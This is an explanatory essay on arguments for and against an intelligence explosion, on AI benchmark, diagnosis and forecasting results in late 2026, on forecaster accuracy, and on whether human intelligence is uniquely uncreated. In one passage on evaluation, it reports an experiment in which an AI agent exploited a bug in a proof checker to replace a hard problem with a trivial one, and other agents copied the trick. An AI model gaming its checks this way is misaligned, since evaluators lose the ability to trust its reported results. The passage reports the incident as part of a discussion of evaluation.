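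These models also leave out possible obstacles. Tadepalli's does not include the computing needed to train new systems and run experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest AI models, but nobody knows whether they do. AI also does not yet do all the research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

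### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has justified expecting the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that its intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed down.

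Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easier ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into research.

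Genewein and colleagues reply that training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours or weeks by giving them more of its computers. This is a good answer to a single eighteenfold rise in difficulty. But if difficulty keeps rising, the number of researchers has to keep rising too, and if the stock of computers is fixed, the increase has to come from better software. $r$ measures the balance between rising difficulty and better software, so the estimates above already account for diminishing returns. However, they come from past research, and $r$ could fall once the easier discoveries have been made.

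Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If a process has ten equally long steps and only nine become faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. This is a serious objection to unlimited acceleration but a weaker one to rapid progress, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. Bottlenecks can also shrink as AI learns to do more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome them, but add that no one has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

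Thorstad's point about physical constraints mainly concerns chips. Some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter less for an intelligence explosion driven by software, which would run on existing chips, but they make the figure of 1.5 in the effective-compute calculation harder to sustain.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess result is less discouraging than it looks, because steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. Chalmers had already noted that changing the scale can make explosive growth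 look ordinary. But weather forecasting supports Thorstad's point, because much more computing has brought only modest gains in a result that people care about directly.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticises particular arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

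In the paper's 2022 preprint, Thorstad examines a model in which Bostrom assumed that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom based this on the idea that roughly constant effort had been doubling computer capacity every 18 months, but the effort behind better chips had risen enormously. His assumption corresponds to an infinite $r$ in the simple model, whereas current estimates are between about 1 and 2.

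These criticisms weaken the amplification premise much more than the extension premise. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. AI could pass the human level through such research at an ordinary pace, without an explosion.

### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues add several frictions to those already described, and in most cases nobody knows whether they would stop progress or only slow it. One is a shortage of data. High-quality text could run out this decade, and models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse. A system can get around this by making many attempts at a problem, checking them and learning from the best, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check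 an answer quickly, but Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may be slower, less reliable and more expensive.

Experiments take time however fast a researcher thinks. Suppose a project needs one month of thinking and nine months of growing cells. An AI system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would reduce the total from ten months to about nine. It could save more time by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations, but simulations are useful only if people already understand the process well enough to model it. AI research has delays too, since a single large training run can take three months or more.

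The "abstraction barrier" is a more basic worry, based on Lerchner's argument that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot discover new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text containing only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If this barrier exists, AI would have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, and it might progress no faster than experimental science.

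The example is less decisive than it seems, because no person living before Newton could have worked out general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries of mathematics and experiments, so a fair comparison would give the AI systems time, instruments and one another's results. Current systems can also do a great deal with existing concepts. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. AlphaZero went beyond human knowledge in a game, but it is not clear that anything similar can work for science, where nobody knows the rules in advance.

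Developers also need a way to tell whether a new system is better, which becomes difficult once it surpasses the people judging it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A loop that rewarded such results would make systems better at passing the test without making them better at mathematics.

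Governments or companies might also slow AI down deliberately, after an accident or because of public opposition.

### Limits on any intelligence

However much AI improved, physics would still limit how fast signals can travel, how much information a given space can hold and how fast a computer can process it. Brains operate far below these limits. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, while light, which no signal can outrun, is 2.5 million times as fast. Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, the 20 watts a brain uses would be enough for almost 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. A common but very rough estimate of the brain's computing is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is millions of times less.

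Mathematics imposes limits too. Perfect play in chess would require a search too large for any computer, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. But programs already beat every human player without perfect play. Gödel's theorem and the halting problem also apply to every computer, but they still allow huge differences in intelligence. Chalmers observes that the whole range from mice to Einstein may lie within what ordinary computers can do.

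Unpredictability is a more practical obstacle. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. This limit would apply to any intelligence, however advanced, and it might have similar trouble predicting economies and wars. It would also need time, energy and materials to build anything.

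These limits rule out an all-powerful AI, but they seldom show whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible. Even when an exact solution to a problem is out of reach, a good approximation may be possible, and often the only way to find out is to look for one.

On a few tasks, AI could at most equal people, because a careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly and nobody can predict a fair lottery draw. Human intelligence as a whole would be at the upper limit only if something similar were true of tasks as different as proving theorems, designing drugs and negotiating treaties. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had come close to such a limit so recently. In chess and Go, people were still well below the limit after centuries of practice.

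## Where AI stands against people in December 2026, and what forecasters expect

Machines passed people at chess and Go years ago. Their record on other intellectual tasks is very uneven in December 2026. AI has helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, yet the best models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Every comparison depends on which people took the test, how much time and help they had, and what counted as success.

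### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. A known formula estimates how many there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is about as small as it could be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

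Volunteers certified the proof within a day, using four checks that the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the vetted statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

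Alpöge supplied part of the strategy. In the announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, he says he had Claude and himself combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he found the right situation in which to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Kakaes, who writes *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, judges that the result needed an expert's guidance, unlike other recent AI results. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone than of what a mathematician and an AI can do together.

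The change was still fast. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported on August 12 that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline dates the finished proof to November 16.

OpenAI's models needed much less help with a large batch of results that the company released in October. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Within days OpenAI had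 withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a more controlled test. Bloom picked 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026 on a list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each AI system had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

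It would be odd to call 3% a failure, because people score zero on a list of open problems by definition. A problem leaves the list as soon as somebody solves it. But since the list excludes everything people have already solved, it can't show whether AI or people are better at mathematics as a whole.

Problems that mathematicians have already solved allow a more even comparison. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten such problems, each with a solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. The exposition was weaker than the mathematics. Only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, and a third of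 ProofCouncil's had negative average scores.

FrontierMath is the best-known mathematics benchmark for AI, and the best models now solve nearly all of its problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it consists of 338 original problems by expert mathematicians, each with an answer that a program can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Some of the rise may be due to Epoch AI fixing errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, since a correct solution is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

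### Diagnosis and forecasting

Medicine offers a more direct comparison with people. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed the same kind of simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

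Microsoft AI announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which overstates the result. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to beat the best human brains in the field. This one has so far beaten only generalists, and a hospital would send a very hard case to specialists. The results on typical cases may matter more, because generalists do see those. But the patients were simulated, so nobody had to examine or reassure them, and the study covers only the reasoning in a doctor's job.

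Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set, so no model can have memorised them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes ForecastBench, which scores predictions about world events. Perfect foresight scores 100 and answering "50%" to everything scores 50. The results were:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) | 68.9 |
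| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that then happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not. So even superforecasters score closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

The tie between superforecasters and AI is provisional because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered later ones, which may have been easier or harder. ForecastBench adjusts for this with a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable over time, and it is collecting new human forecasts.

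### Unfamiliar puzzles and easy questions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how models do without the huge literatures they can learn from in mathematics and medicine. It consists of small interactive puzzles with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve all of the puzzles, but the leading models scored under 1%.

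By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The underlying model was the same in both runs, so much of the difference of about 30 points came from the software around it. The engineers who adapted the setup knew what sort of test it was for, so it is debatable how much credit the model deserves for the perfect score. The people who took the test had no such help, though the puzzles already suited human eyes and habits.

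Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) to find weaknesses in AI models. Its 544 questions are easy for people and are based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted as passed only if a model was right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants, the five averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text.

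A drop from about 97% to 86% matters because small error rates add up over a long piece of work. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps without a mistake 86% of the time, and 100 steps only about 5% of the time. Real systems do better when they notice and correct their errors. Errors of perception are harder to notice, because a model that misreads a diagram may misread it again when it checks.

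### Paid work and long projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on entire freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice what its predecessor Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored.

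A score of 41.3% is closer to parity with the professionals than it looks, because parity is nearer to 50% than to 100%. If two equally good professionals did every project, each would do at least as well as the other about half the time, or somewhat more often if there were ties. This comparison should be read with caution, because the professional's version is always work that somebody delivered, which leaves out freelancers who gave up or did a poor job. A count of wins and losses also does not record how bad the failures are, and an agent's may be much worse than a professional's weaker efforts.

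METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has another measure of performance on long tasks, called the "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds with a given probability. Todd reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate reached three hours in April 2026, a level most forecasters had expected only at the end of the year. He had predicted about six hours by year-end, and in October that prediction seemed on track.

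Six hours is less than a day's work. The horizon would be longer at a 50% success rate and shorter at 99%, so the figure is incomplete without the success rate. It also measures a task by how long a person takes, but tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for AI, and vice versa. The Riemann proof took an AI system and one mathematician a few months, after many mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 150 years. That task would be beyond METR's scale, but it doesn't follow that the same system could run a laboratory for a year.

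### What a test can show about "all tasks"

No set of tests can prove that a machine outperforms people at every intellectual task, because there are always tasks outside the set, but a single task that people reliably do better would disprove it. So evidence for superintelligence can only build up gradually, as researchers look for human advantages and fail to find them. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they search and which kinds of tasks they test.

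The choice of tasks can favor either AI or people. FrontierMath contains only problems whose answers a program can check, which are the easiest kind for developers to train models on. *Humanity's First Exam* contains variants of questions that models had failed, so it reveals more weaknesses than a random sample of easy questions would. The scores are not wrong, but they do not estimate how often AI beats people in general.

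Announced successes are also biased evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, note that companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely say how much mathematicians helped. They add that some solutions may already have been in the literature. These complaints apply less to the Riemann hypothesis than to most results. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of very advanced AI, so it wasn't picked afterwards because it turned out to be easy for machines.

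Contamination means that a model has seen the answers, or something very like them, in training. It is a reasonable worry here because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those that Epoch AI had held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and leaked answers would not explain the second. Open problems avoid the simplest form of contamination because there is no answer to memorise, but a model may still be recombining published methods, as mathematicians often do.

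A model's best performance is enough to show that a machine *could* do something. One success in a thousand attempts is enough for a theorem, because a proof checker can reject the other 999, but that success rate would be useless in surgery. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. To show that machines have overtaken people at a job, researchers also need to measure the worst performance of both. Human performance is not always good, and the physicians in Microsoft's study missed more than half of the typical cases.

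Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. A failure shows what a system did with one budget and one set of tools, and ProofCouncil solved two more problems with the same model by spending about 50 times as much. Newer models also tend to exceed the limits inferred from older ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, written when GPT-5 was a leading model, pooled many attempts by many systems and estimated that all of them together would solve under 70% of the problems. That may well have been right about those systems, but a single newer one now solves 94%.

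### Which human advantages are shrinking

Three of the tests have both an earlier score and a recent one, so they give some idea of the pace.

| Test | What people do | Earlier best AI score | Latest best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | A specialist needs hours or days per problem | 40% (end of 2025) | 94% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | People can solve every puzzle | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |
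| Remote Labor Index | A professional's work sets the standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

Percentages are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, because a score moves slowly near 0 and near 100 even when the underlying ability is improving steadily. Todd attributes some of his forecasting errors to not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, are a better measure. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose 27-fold in 13 months, from 0.026 to 0.70. On FrontierMath, they rose about 23-fold in roughly nine months. In both cases the odds doubled every two to three months.

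If the odds on the Remote Labor Index kept doubling at that rate, the score would pass 90% around September 2027. This extrapolation is a weak forecast, because the remaining projects are the ones current agents find hardest, and some may need abilities the agents lack altogether. But anyone who expects people to keep a large lead at this kind of work needs a reason to think the trend will break soon.

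Ordinary practitioners no longer have an advantage over AI on hard diagnoses or in forecasting world events, and superforecasters have at most a tiny lead. People are still more consistent on easy questions, especially visual ones. Kelly and colleagues have only just published their test of this consistency, so nobody can say how fast the human lead is shrinking.

Other possible human advantages have no good measure. One is learning on the job. A new employee who is of little use in January may be running the project by June, and benchmarks that last minutes or hours can't detect improvement over months. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but that result is too old to be a guide to current models. The ability to carry out projects that take years is just as hard to test, because the test would also take years and the model would be obsolete before it ended. Skill at choosing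 which question to work on is also difficult to score. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was largely to point Claude in a promising direction, which seems to be an example of this skill.

None of these tests involves handling objects, and a system could meet every definition of superintelligence without being able to fold a shirt. Physical skill still matters for interpreting the forecasts, because some cover every task or every job, including those that need hands.

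### Surveys of researchers

The most cited survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports very different answers to two nearly identical questions. In aggregate, the researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116.

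These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation. Respondents may have thought of the obstacles to replacing a whole profession when asked about occupations, or they may have had no settled view and made one up on the spot. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and, with more confidence, showing how widely individual answers vary. Either would be better than quoting 2047 alone, as is common.

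AI Impacts also tests other changes of wording. It asks some respondents for the probability that something will happen by a certain year, and others for the year by which it will reach a certain probability. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that answers are sensitive to such choices, which is why it keeps asking in several ways. It also defends the 15% response rate as typical or high for a survey of this size. Bias in the sample is probably a lesser problem, because the invitation did not mention risk and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. The main problem is that knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting them. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

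In the next survey in the series, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. Within two years of the survey, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a more recent survey, a panel that began in 2025 and will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In early answers, the experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. The panel improves on surveys that ask once about 2047 because it asks the same people repeatedly about things that will soon be settled.

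In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published the views of 350 foreign policy experts on the world of 2035, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The experts disagreed on almost everything, including how capable AI would be. They know about governments and not especially about AI, so their disagreement is better evidence about how unsettled policy circles are than about the technology. The 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* has the opposite weakness, because it covers people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk. One reader commented that such a group is selected for high concern about AI, and probably to some extent for expecting AGI soon, since people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to work on it now.

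### How accurate past forecasts have been

Todd, who writes about AI and had forecast its progress himself, scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had been too cautious. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

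His own record is typical. In 2025 he predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most, but they had reached 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

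AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. Of the five well-known AI predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

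The two records are mostly compatible. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to come from optimists, whom Todd also found too optimistic. Five predictions is also a small sample. AI has tended to pass tests earlier than expected and to change workplaces later than expected. The misses included predictions about the radiology profession and about agents joining the workforce, whereas the forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about benchmark scores.

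*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over all coding and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Unusually, its writers made many specific, dated predictions and then graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they expected it to take longer because growth in computing and staff was likely to slow. So far, progress has been modestly slower than in a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. Grading the 2025 predictions can't test the scenario's boldest claims, which are about 2027 and later.

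### Forecasts in late 2026

The Riemann proof came much earlier than forecasters expected. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the hypothesis would be resolved in about 2035, and in July the forecast date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that some users rarely update their entries, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a proof within a 40-day window. It put the chance at 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

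Some people then moved sharply in the other direction. On betting markets, the probability that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but thinks 5% was too low. One result in number theory should not move a sensible estimate that far, so at least one of the two probabilities was badly wrong.

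The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind for similar reasons. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

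How far that inference goes depends on why AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should carry over to anything that can be definitively tested, including making better AI. Much of AI research can be tested this way, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error. Extending the inference to "every field" is a bigger step, because there may be no quick test of a lawyer's advice or a plan for a city. To meet Patel's date in those fields, developers would need either a way to train AI without such tests or a great deal of transfer from fields that have them.

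The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. They disagree by less than the ten years between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040, because full automation may require capable robots and many years of building, which AI doesn't need to match experts at intellectual work. Both dates are decades before the 2116 that researchers gave three years earlier for the automation of all occupations.

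## Whether human intelligence is the only one not created by another intelligence

If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, people may soon outperform it on very few intellectual tasks. But future AI achievements cannot change how human intelligence came about, so its origin could be a lasting difference. One proposed difference is that human intelligence is the only known intelligence not created by another intelligence.

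No well-known thinker seems to have defended the claim in those words, though some have come close. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) argues that every technology indirectly uses the millions of years of evolution that produced its makers. In his view, a machine came out of that evolution just as his nose did. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, the AI pioneer Sutton distinguishes replicators from designed things. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. AIs are designed, and Sutton expects them to design other AIs.

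Neither Scaruffi nor Sutton says that people are unique. Sutton counts every animal as a replicator, and Scaruffi's point is about machines. The origin claim adds the word "only", which is the hardest part to defend.

### Which intelligences count

Human intelligence is not the only one that evolved without being created by another intelligence. Apes, crows and octopuses evolved too, and they are intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word. An article on the website Rorotoko (2026) rejects the related idea that human intelligence is the only natural one, citing dogs and cats, and arguably mushrooms, grass and trees.

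The claim needs a narrower sense of intelligence, such as intelligence at the human level, with language and knowledge that builds up over generations. There is some reason to draw the line there besides making the claim true. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* reports that the biologist John Maynard Smith counted human intelligence, which he derived from language, among eight major transitions in four billion years of evolution. The other seven affected between thousands and billions of species, while this one affected only one. Ranking it equally with the others seems conceited if intelligence is a continuous spectrum, but not if language marks a real break.

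Our extinct relatives complicate even the narrow version of the claim. Neanderthals made complex tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours, and our ancestors had children with them. If they also reasoned and talked as we do, *Homo sapiens* is not the only species whose human-level intelligence evolved. Counting Neanderthals as human, as many scientists do, would preserve the claim, but its truth would then depend partly on which species survived. If Neanderthals still lived in Europe as a separate people, few would find it natural to speak of a single human intelligence.

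The word "known" also limits the claim considerably. Whether people are the only intelligence in the universe is one of the great unanswered questions of science, according to Wolfram Science's *Intelligence in the Universe*. *Intelligence Primer* (2020) describes an "n = 1 problem", meaning that we have only ourselves as an example. Astronomers have examined very few planets closely enough to notice a civilisation, so the claim reflects how little anyone has looked much more than how rare minds like ours are.

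### What it takes to create a mind

Other intelligent beings help to form every human mind. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, observes that people learn with and through others. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* argues that young animals benefit from a long childhood, when they try out new behaviour in play, and from social life, which lets them copy useful discoveries. Monkeys in Japan, for example, copied the methods one female had invented for washing sand off food.

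Other minds may have shaped the evolution of human intelligence as well as its development in each person. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that human brains began to grow when people formed societies. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that mate choice mattered. If our ancestors preferred witty and inventive partners, their descendants would have become wittier and more inventive.

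But nobody who picked an amusing partner was trying to improve the brains of people living ten thousand generations later. This suggests a stricter sense of "create", in which a creator intends to produce an intelligence and devises the process that produces it. Parents may hope for a clever child, but they rely on a process they inherited. AI developers choose the design of the network, the rule by which it learns and the score it is trained to raise.

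Sutton instead bases the difference on understanding. He says that parents do not know how their children's intelligence works, whereas designed intelligence is intelligence we do understand. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, however, says in a September 2026 essay that modern AI is grown more than designed, and that developers cannot explain step by step how its abilities arise. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) describes the essay. If Pachocki is right, a developer may understand a finished model little better than a parent understands a child's brain. The difference between them is that the developer's profession invented the process that produces the model.

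Even in the stricter sense, creation is a matter of degree. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Dog breeding is an intermediate case, because breeders chose which animals had puppies but did not invent dogs or heredity. A sheepdog's intelligence is therefore partly a human creation. If parents picked embryos for predicted intelligence, their children's intelligence would be slightly more of a human creation too. So human intelligence is uncreated to a very high degree, but not completely.

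### Whether evolution is itself an intelligence

In 1802 the clergyman William Paley argued that living things, like a watch, must have an intelligent maker. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* contrasts this with the biologist Richard Dawkins's view that accidental mutation and natural selection are enough to explain them. Most people who find it plausible that human intelligence is the only one not created by another intelligence side with Dawkins and assume that evolution is not an intelligence. Some biologists now compare evolution to learning, which gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

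The simplest connection is mathematical. Suppose a population contains several variants of a gene. The equation on the left gives each variant's share in the next generation, and the one on the right, Bayes' rule, gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

$$p_i' = p_i \,\frac{f_i}{\bar f} \qquad\qquad P(H_i \mid E) = P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

- $p_i$ is the present share of variant $i$, and $p_i'$ is its share a generation later.
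- $f_i$ is the average number of copies that each copy of variant $i$ leaves, and $\bar f$ is the average for the whole population.
- $P(H_i)$ is the probability of hypothesis $i$ before the evidence $E$ comes in.
- $P(E \mid H_i)$ is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and $P(E)$ is its average over all the hypotheses.

If two variants are equally common and one leaves three times as many copies as the other, their shares become 75% and 25%. A learner who starts with two equally likely hypotheses, then sees evidence three times as probable under one of them, should assign them probabilities of 75% and 25%. This exact match does little to prove that natural selection is a form of learning, because the same equation describes money in savings accounts with different interest rates, which involves no learning.

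*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) makes the stronger claim that evolution can use past experience to direct later changes towards favourable outcomes. *Intelligent design without a creator?* (Watson, 2017) uses the example of an animal's legs to explain how this could work. If the front and back legs vary independently, a taller animal needs several separate mutations, and an animal with only its front legs lengthened may be worse off than before. If past selection has linked the legs, a single mutation lengthens them all. The links are connections between genes, and Watson's group found that selection changes them much as training changes the connections in a neural network. Evolution can therefore get better at evolving. In a University of Southampton article, Watson says that natural selection is enough to produce "significant features of intelligent problem-solving".

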